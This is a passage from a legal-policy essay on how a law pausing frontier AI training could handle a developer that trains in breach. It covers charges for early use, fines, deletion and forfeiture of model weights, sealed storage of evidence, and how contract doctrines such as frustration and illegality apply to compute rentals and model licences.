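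The merger rules would be the hardest for an AI authority to copy, because they work only if there are experienced staff who can keep to a timetable, which the Commission already has. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the pause would continue until a new department was fully staffed. For much of that time there might be nobody to make decisions, so a licence signed in the first week could remain in doubt for years.

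Treating silence as approval would also be dangerous. If the Commission lets a harmful merger through, customers may pay higher prices, whereas an AI authority that missed a deadline might allow the release of a model that helps people make weapons. Treating silence as refusal would protect the public but harm customers when the authority was slow. A pause law could instead let either party leave the contract if the authority had not decided within, say, 90 days of receiving a complete application. The customer would get its money back, and the developer would still need approval before anyone could use the model.

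The sanctions rule suits sales of weights, which a pause law should make void. If a buyer later proved that it could keep the weights secure, the authority could license the sale and so repair the defect in ownership. The buyer should not receive a copy before then, because refusing a licence would not retrieve a file that had already been stolen.

The state aid cases offer the most useful idea for licences to use a model, which is to decide on future use separately from past conduct. The authority can let an approved model stay in use without treating the developer as having obeyed the law. It then has to decide what the developer owes for having acted early.

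### The price of being early

In the invented example, the developer resumes training in breach of the pause on 10 April 2027 and finishes on 20 May. Suppose the authority tests the model and approves it on 28 August, the day the pause ends. By then the model has existed for 100 days. If the authority copied CELF and charged interest at an assumed 10% a year on the $1 billion that the developer spent, the developer would owe:

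$1 billion × 10% × 100/365 ≈ $27 million

The developer could pay this out of the $50 million licence it signed on 1 June and have almost half the fee left.

The figure of 100 days also understates the head start. A developer that obeyed the law and stopped on 1 March could not have resumed until 28 August. With another 40 days of training to do, it would have finished on 7 October, 140 days after the developer in breach. Charging interest for 140 days would raise the bill only to about $38 million.

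A better method is to follow the reasoning in CELF, not just copy the remedy. The judges chose interest because a recipient that waited for its subsidy would have had to pay interest on a loan. A developer that waits in the middle of a training run mainly pays for idle machines. At $100 million a month, 140 days of rent comes to about $460 million, roughly 17 times the $27 million charge. The authority should reduce this amount if the developer proves that it could have sublet the machines or used them for lawful work.

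Even $460 million would take away only what the developer saved, not what it gained by reaching the market first. Suppose the lead brings in $1 billion of profit, because large customers sign with the first company to offer such a model and then stay. The breach would be worth $1.46 billion. In the economist Gary Becker's analysis of punishment, a company that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If officials discover half of all breaches, the total penalty has to be above $2.9 billion to deter this one, and the $27 million charge is less than 1% of that.

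If fines were capped at 10% of turnover, as in merger control, only a company with a turnover of at least $29 billion could be fined $2.9 billion. A start-up with a turnover of $2 billion would risk at most $200 million, although investors might value its lead at many times that sum. A pause law could instead set the maximum at 10% of turnover or three times the cost of the training run, whichever is higher. Three times the cost would be $3 billion for the developer in the example. The threat of prison would also deter managers who would be willing to let the company pay a fine.

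The charge and the fine should remain separate. A developer that honestly misread the law still saved the rent and should pay the charge, but it may not deserve a fine. Separating them also lets the authority collect the charge without having to prove intent, which may take years.

The authority could offset the developer's lead with a delay instead of a charge. It could approve the model on 28 August but forbid the developer to use or license it for another 140 days, until 15 January 2028. Rivals that had obeyed the pause would get a chance to catch up, and nobody would have to estimate what the lead was worth. This would work well for sales to the public, which officials can see, but badly for use inside the company, which is as hard to police here as under Amodei's waiting period. The engineers would also remember what they had learned from training the model.

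### Whether late approval rewards the breach

CELF depends on the idea that a favourable decision shows the breach did not defeat the standstill's purpose. This holds for a pause only if its sole purpose is to keep unsafe models out of use. If legislators also wanted time to hire inspectors, write rules or negotiate with other countries, a later finding that the model was safe would not give them that time back. The breach might also have led other developers to break the pause for fear of falling behind.

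The judges also required no payment for the risk that competitors had run, because it had not materialised. That is reasonable for a book subsidy. But if the developer's untested model could have helped someone make a nerve agent, the public faced a serious danger for 100 days, and the authority should count that danger when it sets the fine, even though nothing happened. Courts likewise punish drunk drivers who get home safely.

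A late application puts pressure on officials as well. By August, hospitals may have built the model into their systems, and the developer will warn that switching it off would disrupt them. An official who would have refused permission in April may find it hard to refuse then. The law should therefore forbid the authority to consider disruption or expense caused by the breach, and should let developers that waited have their models examined first. If the authority refuses approval, it may also have to decide whether the developer must destroy the model.

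Approval should normally take effect only from the day the authority gives it. From then on, the authority could no longer set aside the licence of 1 June, so the customer could plan ahead. But the developer should forfeit the fee for the 88 days before approval, which is about $12 million if the $50 million buys one year of access. The money would go to the customer as a refund, or to the state if the customer knew of the breach. The authority should subtract this sum from any fine based on the developer's profits, so that the developer does not lose the same money twice.

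An approval may itself be unlawful. If a campaign group challenged the decision of 28 August in court and won a year later, a law that followed CELF would apply the charge for that year too, and even the weak version based on interest would exceed $125 million. This would discourage developers from rushing a doubtful model into service while a lawsuit was pending. It would also give campaigners and rivals a reason to sue over every approval, so the law should set a short deadline for challenges, perhaps 60 days from publication.

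Some people who break a pause deserve retroactive approval. For example, a small company might rent computers from a cloud provider whose meter undercounts the operations, and cross the threshold without knowing it. The three conditions that protect a bank under the sanctions rules would work here with little change. The company would have to show that it did not break the pause wilfully, that it had no reasonable cause to suspect the meter was wrong, and that it reported the full facts promptly once it found out. The authority could then validate the company's licences from the day they were signed and waive the fine. It should still test the model before anyone continues to use it, because the model may be dangerous even if the company made an honest mistake.

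## Dealing with a model trained in breach

Declaring the training run void would not affect the model's weights. If the authority in the invented example refuses to approve the finished model, the developer will still have a working copy, and someone will have to decide what happens to it.

### What a forbidden run leaves behind

Weights are easy to copy and hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The developer will normally have several copies, because it keeps backups and loads the model onto many servers at once. Customers and cloud providers may have others.

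Anyone with access to the model can also use its answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large model R1. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a five-thousandth of the threshold in the House bill. A pause based only on the size of each run would not cover it. The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, addresses a related problem, foreign adversaries extracting technical features from closed American models.

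The engineers also learn from the run which data helped, which settings made training unstable, and how much the last 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations improved the model, so a company that deletes the model can still know how to build it again. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) raised a similar issue when it asked whether an early deletion order destroyed a company's intellectual property rights or only the software that put them to use.

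### The FTC's deletion orders

Most experience with deleting models comes from cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC's complaints in these cases were mostly about how companies had obtained or used people's data.

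| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data, then using it to target advertisements | The data, and any algorithms or equations that originated from it |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | The photos of users who had closed their accounts, and models developed with improperly used data |
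| WW International and its app Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | The data, and models developed with it |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Photos and videos of customers, and models derived from them |

All four orders covered models that came from the data "in whole or in part". The FTC's 2023 order against the camera maker Ring made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received its data to delete models trained on it, according to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review of the scholarship for Jotwell. Such an instruction has limited force because the recipients were not parties to the order.

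Companies showed compliance mainly by swearing to it. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its models and required a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes a consent order that let a company keep information it needed as evidence in a pending lawsuit. The company had to list what it was keeping and why, then swear that it had deleted the material within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended.

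These cases offer little evidence of how a large AI developer would respond. Cambridge Analytica entered insolvency in 2018, before the order. Everalbum closed its photo app in August 2020, but its face recognition business, Paravision, was still operating after the FTC published the proposed order, according to the law firm Weil (2021). A company can survive deleting a model if it has others or can train a lawful replacement.

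In July 2023 an FTC official called the deletion remedy a "significant part" of the agency's strategy on AI, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The FTC used similar wording against two data brokers, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, in January 2025. It has since become more reluctant to require deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he kept it as an option. The FTC's settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion.

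OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that after the settlement Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April that it had deleted the data. It then told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them, so it may have benefited from the photos for more than a decade.

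The remedy still has support outside the agency. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends data deletion and disgorgement for harms from social media and chatbots. It drew on interviews and meetings with technologists and state attorneys general's offices.

### What copyright cases have left intact

Copyright owners have a clearer legal basis for asking a court to destroy a model. The US Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can reproduce unlawful copies. The New York Times relied on this when it asked a court to destroy OpenAI's GPT models that incorporate its journalism. But courts don't have to use this power, and Wilf-Townsend explains that they weigh the harm to each side, the public interest and whether money would be enough.

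The best-known settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to delete any models. Authors had sued over books that the company downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

Warner Music's settlement with Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, went further. Suno said in November 2025 that it would launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. But a company can retire a model by withdrawing it from customers, without deleting the weights.

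Two European courts disagreed about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. A Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and ordered the company to stop storing and reproducing them. In London, the High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the images. On the London court's reasoning, there would be no infringing copy to destroy. A pause law can avoid this dispute by basing deletion on the forbidden training rather than on what the weights contain.

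### The objections to deletion

Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can stop continuing harm and deter companies, but thinks the FTC's wording could lead to absurd results. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because even a trace of unlawful data would require deleting the whole model. By his estimate, Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data, yet if using them had been unlawful, OpenAI would have to delete the model. The threat of deletion would also let someone with a small claim demand a huge settlement.

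He would have courts estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, and then consider the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and milder remedies. Kaminski replies in Jotwell that deletion is attractive because it avoids valuation problems, and that measuring this share would bring them back. She also notes that the FTC used deletion more after the Supreme Court restricted its monetary remedies in 2021. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, had defended deletion as a way to tell companies that collecting data illegally to train AI was "not worth it".

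The objection about proportion is much weaker for a pause. Unlawful data is usually mixed in throughout training, so a company cannot remove its effects by going back a few weeks. A developer that breaks a pause, by contrast, may have a checkpoint from the day before the breach, and deleting everything after it removes what the developer gained from the breach while leaving the lawful work. A developer that crossed a threshold by honest mistake deserves more leniency. Wilf-Townsend compares innocent AI companies to landowners who unknowingly build a few inches over a boundary, whom courts often order to pay the neighbour rather than demolish the building.

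Smaller models trained on the forbidden model's answers need a narrower rule than the FTC's. If customers posted some of those answers on public websites, and dozens of other developers later collected the pages as training data, the FTC's wording, "in whole or in part", would cover all their models. A pause law should instead require deletion of models that start from the forbidden weights, and of models deliberately trained on the forbidden model's answers by someone who knew of the breach. A person who distilled the model innocently should have to submit the result for testing and could keep it if it is safe.

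The legal scholar Christina Lee worries that deleting a model can hurt the many businesses that may have built products on it, while barely affecting the company at fault. She compares some deletion orders to product recalls, which range from warnings and minor repairs to stopping production and refunding buyers. She accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. The authority could give customers time to move to another product if the model has an ordinary defect, but it should not do so if the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

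Deletion is also hard to prove. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a government storeroom in Maryland, decades after countries had agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories. Officials can search for a known file of weights by its hash, a short string computed from the contents, but changing one weight produces a different hash. A hidden copy is harder to use than to store. Running an uncompressed two-terabyte model takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so inspectors should watch data centres as well as disks. Rewards for employees who report hidden copies would help, because making a manager swear that every copy was deleted deters lying only if someone might expose the lie.

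### Taking the model away

The penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act include forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the state, but the Constitution limits how much the government can take as punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 without declaring it. The Supreme Court held that forfeiting all of it would be an excessive fine, because his only offence was failing to report the money. Deliberately training a dangerous model is much more serious, but taking a model worth billions might be excessive if the developer went slightly over the limit because of a faulty meter.

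Forfeiting a car takes it away from the driver, but a developer who forfeits a model's weights may still have copies, so forfeiture needs to be combined with a deletion order. Governments also routinely sell forfeited property, and selling the weights would defeat the purpose of forfeiting them.

The state then has to keep the model secure. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals in England. A seized model would also attract thieves. Officials might want to use it themselves, for example to find weaknesses in another country's networks. A pause law should forbid any official use except testing and gathering evidence.

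Immediate destruction would remove those risks but could ruin a prosecution. Prosecutors may be able to prove from bills and computer logs how many operations the developer performed, but the court may need to examine the model itself to decide how dangerous it was. The developer may also need the model to show that officials tested it badly. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

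Sealed storage is a compromise. US copyright law already lets courts impound disputed articles during a lawsuit. For a model, a technician could encrypt one copy, erase the rest, and split the key into three shares, held by the court, the authority and an independent laboratory. Under a secret-sharing method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, any two holders can reconstruct the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. The arrangement fails if two holders collude or someone kept an unencrypted copy, so the storage should end on a fixed event, such as the end of the last appeal. The holders can then destroy their shares, which makes the file unreadable.

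### Making the model worthless to its owner

A ban on use or sale, which a court can impose by injunction, is the mildest remedy because the court can lift it. It suits the first weeks of an investigation, when the authority does not yet know whether the model is dangerous. It is weaker as a permanent remedy, since the company keeps the weights and could secretly go on using them.

An order to surrender profits takes money from the developer but leaves it with the model. Wilf-Townsend explains that the usual measure is the net profit attributable to the wrong, so the amount depends heavily on which costs the developer can deduct. Suppose the customer that pays $50 million for its licence costs the developer $8 million to serve. If the developer can deduct only that cost, the profit is $42 million. If it can also deduct the $1 billion it spent on the model, there is no profit to surrender.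 In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a securities case, the Supreme Court said that courts must generally deduct legitimate expenses. A pause law should state that the cost of forbidden training is not a legitimate expense.

The developer might then argue that 60% of the computing was lawful, so it should keep 60% of the profit, about $25 million. But without the other 40%, it would have had no finished model to license on 1 June. Even a strict rule would not capture what the company gains from using the model internally, because nobody pays a fee for that use.

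An authority could also refuse future licences. American drug law bars companies convicted of certain crimes connected with applications to sell generic medicines from submitting new applications for one to ten years. The refusal should also cover the model and any later version built from its weights, because a company's managers could otherwise easily avoid the ban by selling the weights to a new firm. Refusing every application from a large developer for ten years would punish its customers and help its rivals, so a long ban makes sense only for deliberate or repeated breaches.

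### The finished model, the checkpoint and the customer's copy

Suppose the authority tests the developer's model and refuses approval on 28 August 2027 because the model gives useful help with nerve agents. The developer should have to stop running it that day. Technicians should seal one encrypted copy as evidence and supervise the deletion of the rest within two weeks, including backups and versions the developer has fine-tuned. A manager should swear to the deletion, and inspectors should check storage records and the use of the chips. When the criminal case and all appeals have ended, the court should order the encryption key destroyed.

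The developer should be allowed to keep its checkpoint from 1 March, which it made lawfully. The authority should test the checkpoint too, because it may already have the dangerous ability. If the developer could resume training on 28 August, it would finish on the same date as if it had obeyed the pause. Repeating the last 40 days of training would cost about $130 million in rent. The authority should reduce the charge for acting early, since deletion removes the rest of the head start. But the developer should have to explain what it will change, because the same data and settings would probably produce the same dangerous model.

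If the developer has overwritten its lawful checkpoint, it should still lose the finished model. Otherwise any company planning a breach would destroy its own checkpoint first and then argue that deleting the model would leave it with nothing.

Suppose the customer downloaded a copy of the model to its own servers on 1 June. It should have to disconnect the copy, and any version it has fine-tuned, as soon as the authority notifies it, then delete them and swear that it has done so. A customer that knew nothing of the breach is protected from punishment but should still have to do this, because the copy is just as dangerous. The customer can keep ordinary documents and software that it produced with the model, but not instructions for a nerve agent or a collection of answers it made to train another model.

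The state could try to stop the engineers from publishing what they learned, but American courts rarely allow such orders. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The authority can instead collect the developer's research logs and share any safety findings with companies that waited. It should keep secret the methods that made the model more capable, because publishing them would help other developers build it.

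## Contracts caught by a pause

The developer's contracts still have to be sorted out even if the authority deletes every copy of the forbidden model. Before the pause, while training was lawful, the developer rented its computers and perhaps promised models to customers. Those contracts are valid, and the dispute is about who bears the loss when one side cannot perform or no longer has a use for the contract. But the parties made the licence of 1 June 2027 in breach of the pause, so a court may refuse to help either party.

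### A reservoir that the war interrupted

In July 1914 the contractors Dick, Kerr agreed to build a reservoir for London's water board within six years. In February 1916 the Minister of Munitions ordered them to stop and requisitioned part of their plant. Nobody knew when they could resume or what labour would cost by then, and the contractors wanted to be free of the job. The board insisted that the contract was still in force, since the board's engineer could give the contractors more time for "difficulties, impediments, or obstructions whatsoever and howsoever occasioned".

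The board won at first. In August 1916, an MP asked the Prime Minister whether he would legislate to define the position of contractors in wartime, and the Prime Minister replied that the question was under consideration (Hansard, 1916). The House of Lords eventually ruled for the contractors in *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr and Company, Limited* (1918), holding that the contract was over. According to the case summary *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick Kerr and Co Ltd*, the character and length of the interruption had fundamentally changed the conditions of the contract. The power to extend time was meant for ordinary delays, and finishing the reservoir after the war would have been a different job.

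Under English law, a contract is frustrated when a later event makes performance impossible, unlawful or radically different from what was agreed. The contract then ends automatically, and neither side owes damages for the work left undone. Extra cost and delay alone are not enough. In *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), a builder had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months, but labour was scarce and the work took 22 months. The House of Lords held the builder to the contract because the houses were the ones it had promised, even though they took longer and cost more to build.

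A party also cannot rely on an obstacle it created. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company that operated five trawlers received only three fishing licences from the Canadian government. It assigned them to other boats and stopped paying for a trawler it had chartered. It still owed the hire because it had chosen which boats to license. By the same reasoning, a developer that slows down voluntarily, as Anthropic has with its next pretraining run, gets no relief from its contracts.

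When a contract is frustrated, one side may be left holding money it has not earned. A Polish company had paid £1,000 towards machinery from Leeds when the German invasion of 1939 frustrated the contract. In *Fibrosa Spolka Akcyjna v Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour Ltd* (1942), the House of Lords ordered the maker to return all of it because the buyer had received nothing, even though the maker had already spent money on the work. Parliament changed the law the next year, and an English court can now let the recipient keep enough to cover its expenses.

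### The American rules

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the common law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 264, a government order that makes a duty impracticable to perform counts as an event the parties assumed would not happen. The party that can't perform is then normally excused, unless it was at fault or the contract puts the risk on it.

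Section 265 covers frustration of purpose, where both sides can still perform but the bargain has become pointless for one of them. If a person rents a balcony to watch a parade and the city cancels the parade, they can still use the balcony but would probably not have to pay.

Under section 269, a temporary obstacle only suspends the duty to perform. The duty returns when the obstacle ends, unless performing it then would be materially more burdensome than if there had been no interruption. Suppose that in February 2027 the developer in the invented example promised a group of hospitals its new model by 15 April. If it obeys the pause, it cannot finish the model before 7 October. Section 269 protects it from a claim for late delivery, but the promise still binds it. The hospitals do not have to wait indefinitely and could probably cancel if they needed the model that summer.

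Section 2-615 of the *Uniform Commercial Code*, which nearly every state has enacted, covers sales of goods, including AI chips. A seller that delays or fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government order is not in breach, even if the order later proves invalid. The seller must tell its customers promptly and divide fairly among them whatever it can still deliver. A chip supplier with unfilled foreign orders would rely on this section if S. 4214's export ban became law.

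### Why the expected length matters

While the obstacle still exists, the parties have to decide whether a duty is suspended or has ended, so courts judge that decision by what the parties could reasonably expect at the time. In *Embiricos v Sydney Reid* (1914), war between Greece and Turkey in 1912 seemed likely to keep a Greek ship from passing the Dardanelles, and the charterer gave up the voyage. Turkey then unexpectedly let Greek ships through for a while. The court held that the charterer had been entitled to act on the probabilities without waiting to see what happened.

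When a pause has a fixed length, both sides can compare it with the time left on the contract. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), a city council closed the only road to a warehouse for about 20 months. The tenant had a ten-year lease and would still have about three years to use the building after the road reopened. The House of Lords held that the tenant had to keep paying rent. On that reasoning, a 180-day pause would barely disrupt a five-year rental of computers but would use up a very short one. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Elon Musk described SpaceX's original deal to supply Anthropic with computing as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side.

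If a pause lasts until a new department is fully staffed, as under Sanders and Casar's bill, nobody can make this comparison. A company that waits may pay for idle machines for years. If it leaves and a judge later decides that the pause only suspended the contract, it owes damages. Dick, Kerr waited 21 months from the stop order to the final ruling, more than three times as long as the invented pause. The half-built data centre under S. 4214 would be much like the reservoir, with an idle crew and no date for resuming, and its contractor could argue strongly that the contract had ended.

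### What computing contracts provide

These rules mostly apply where the contract has not dealt with the problem. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control interferes with performance, and usually lists examples such as floods, wars and government orders. The verbs in the clause affect how serious the interference must be. *Tennants (Lancashire) Ltd v. C. S. Wilson & Co., Ltd* (1917) concerned a clause that let a chemicals seller suspend delivery during contingencies "preventing or hindering" it. The First World War had cut off the German supply. The seller could still have supplied this buyer by neglecting its other customers, so the war had not prevented delivery, but the House of Lords held that the war had hindered it.

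Many such clauses make an exception for payment. The standard customer agreement of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, excuses delays caused by government orders but not a failure to pay. If a pause barred a customer from training, the customer would still owe its bill. Many clauses also let either party end the contract if the event lasts longer than, say, 90 days. Halfway through a 180-day pause, a developer could end a rental if prices had fallen, or the owner could end it if they had risen.

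A change-of-law clause deals specifically with new legislation. It may raise the price to cover a supplier's cost of complying, or let a customer cancel for a fee if a statute bars the intended use. It protects a developer better than a general force majeure clause does because it can apply to the duty to pay.

Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering shows how much money depends on such wording. The company has purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity (an arrangement lawyers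 call take-or-pay).

The Amazon contract runs until April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, and that it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. A pause on training would not be a breach by Amazon, so it would not let Anthropic cancel. Spread evenly over ten years, $110 billion comes to about $5.4 billion for 180 days. If Amazon measures the shortfall only at the end, Anthropic could stop for 180 days and make up the spending over the following nine years, but it could not do that after a pause of eight years.

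The contract with SpaceX is easier to leave. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If a 180-day pause began on 1 April 2027, Anthropic could give notice that day and pay roughly $9 billion during the pause instead of $18 billion, but it would lose access to the machines. SpaceX could also give notice, even if Anthropic wanted to keep them.

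Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, so who bears the loss depends on the kind of pause. If S. 4214 stopped Microsoft from finishing a data centre, Anthropic could probably cancel that part of the order and leave Microsoft with the loss. If Congress banned training after Microsoft had delivered the capacity, Anthropic would have to pay for machines it could not use for training. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a further $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depends on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. A construction moratorium could release Anthropic from much of that commitment too.

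Anthropic's customers have made few matching promises. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can use less or leave with little or no notice. A pause that made its models less attractive could reduce the company's income within weeks while most of its computing bills continued.

The prospectus also bears on whether a pause was foreseeable. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident anywhere in the industry could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a second warning, that changing laws make the development and use of AI uncertain. Neither warning mentions a pause by name, and a risk factor addressed to investors does not change a contract with Amazon, but a supplier could cite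 the warnings to show that Anthropic had foreseen government intervention and promised to pay anyway. A pause bill has been before Congress since September 2026, so a developer that signs a computing contract now and wants relief during a pause should ask for it in writing.

### Who owes the $590 million

The developer in the invented example rents its computers for $100 million a month, or about $590 million over the 180-day pause. If it obeys the law throughout, how much it owes depends on how the pause affects the rental contract.

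| The rental contract | The developer | The computers' owner |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Owes about $590 million, but keeps whatever it earns from lawful use of the machines | Receives its rent |
| Is suspended until 28 August | Owes nothing for the pause and gets the machines back afterwards | Loses up to $590 million, less what it earns from short lettings |
| Ends on 1 March | Owes nothing more, but must find other machines for August | Can let the machines to anyone, at whatever price it can get |

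In most cases the contract would continue, so the developer would owe the full rent. Section 264 would help it little, because the pause forbids training, not renting computers or paying for them. The developer would have to argue under section 265 that the rental had lost its purpose. A car dealer made that argument in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), after the government restricted sales of new cars during the Second World War, and lost. The California Supreme Court held that he still owed rent for his premises because he could use them for other business and the risk of war had been foreseeable when he signed.

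A large AI company would usually have other uses for its machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and running its models internally. But the company treats all its computing as one shared resource, and customers wanted more than it could supply, so during a pause it could move much of the idle capacity to serving existing models. A start-up that had rented machines for a single training run, and had no customers yet, would have a better case.

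If the contract instead required the supplier to train a particular model for the developer, the pause would forbid the supplier's own performance. That would suspend the supplier's duty, and the developer could withhold payment until training resumed.

### Contracts made in breach

Unless a statute specifies the effect of a forbidden contract, as section 26 of the Financial Services and Markets Act does, courts decide it under the doctrine of illegality. The leading English case is *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Mr Patel gave Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never arrived, but Mr Mirza kept the money and argued that no court should help a man who had agreed to commit a crime.

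In Patel v Mirza (2016), all nine judges of the UK Supreme Court held that Mr Mirza had to repay the money. Lord Toulson, for the majority, said a court should consider the purpose of the law the parties broke, other public policies that refusing the claim might damage, and whether refusal would be proportionate. Three judges rejected this approach, including Lord Sumption, who objected that it replaced legal rules with judges' discretion. That discretion makes it harder to predict whether a customer suing for $50 million would win.

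Mr Patel asked only for his money back. If he had claimed profits from the bet, he would have been asking the court to give effect to the crime rather than undo it, and his claim would have been much harder to win.

Under section 178 of the Restatement, an American court refuses to enforce a promise if a statute says so, or if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The court weighs what the parties justifiably expected and what they would forfeit against the strength of the policy, how far refusal would advance it, how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct relates to the promise. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was part of a scheme to restrict the onion market. The US Supreme Court made him pay because the price was fair and paying it did not carry out the unlawful part of the scheme.

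The rent for the 40 days from 10 April, when the developer was training in breach, comes to about $130 million. In *Pearce v Brooks* (1866), coachbuilders hired out a carriage to a woman they knew would use it to attract clients as a prostitute, and the court refused to let them recover the hire. The same objection would apply to the computer's owner if it knew about the forbidden run. Otherwise, it could collect the rent.

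### The licence of 1 June

Suppose the customer has not paid the $50 million and the developer sues. If the pause law forbids deployment, the developer deliberately promised in the licence to do what Congress had banned, and it would probably lose under section 178. If the law forbids only training, the licence is only indirectly connected to the breach, and the developer could compare itself to the onion seller. A customer that had used the model all summer might well have to pay for it.

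Suppose instead that the customer paid on 1 June for a year's access without knowing of the breach, and the authority shuts the model down on 28 August. The Restatement lets a party who was excusably ignorant of the facts recover what it paid. A court might deduct the value of the 88 days of use, about $12 million, so the customer would get back between $38 million and $50 million.

The customer may also have spent $20 million building a product on the model. English law offers a way to recover such a loss. In *Strongman v Sincock* (1955), an architect promised his builders that he would get the building licences the law then required, but he did not get enough of them. The builders could not sue for the price of the unlicensed work, but they recovered the same amount as damages for the broken promise. Customers should therefore ask developers to promise in writing that they trained the model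 lawfully.

A customer that knew about the breach would have less protection in the United States, where a court may let the developer keep the money unless the customer withdrew before receiving access. After *Patel v Mirza*, an English court would be more likely to order repayment, minus the value of the customer's use of the model, since letting the developer keep the $50 million would not deter anyone from training another model.

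### Clauses for a pause law

A legislature can settle much of this in advance with a clause such as "A contractual duty that this Act forbids a person to perform does not fall due until 30 days after the prohibition ends." This would protect the developer against the hospitals' claim for late delivery, and it mostly restates section 269 in plainer terms. Extending the clause to rent would be a much bigger step, because the owner would lose the $590 million but still owe its own lenders and electricity supplier. Congress would have to suspend those debts as well or let the owner fail.

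The law could bar termination: "No party may end a contract because of this Act before 28 August 2027." Britain's Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 stops most suppliers from ending a contract just because a customer has entered an insolvency procedure, though a supplier can ask a court for permission if continuing would cause it hardship. A similar bar would keep owners from ending developers' contracts during a pause and renting out the machines at a higher price. It would suit only a pause with a fixed end, because in an open-ended one it could tie people for years to contracts that no longer served any purpose.

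The least intrusive clause would leave losses with whoever bears them under the contract: "Nothing in this Act relieves a person of a duty to pay money, except as the contract provides." Large developers have lawyers to negotiate for them and can bargain for a right to end the contract, like the one in the contract between Anthropic and SpaceX. The clause is harsher on a start-up that signed a supplier's standard form. It also puts more pressure on developers to resume training secretly, because a developer could be paying $100 million a month for idle machines.

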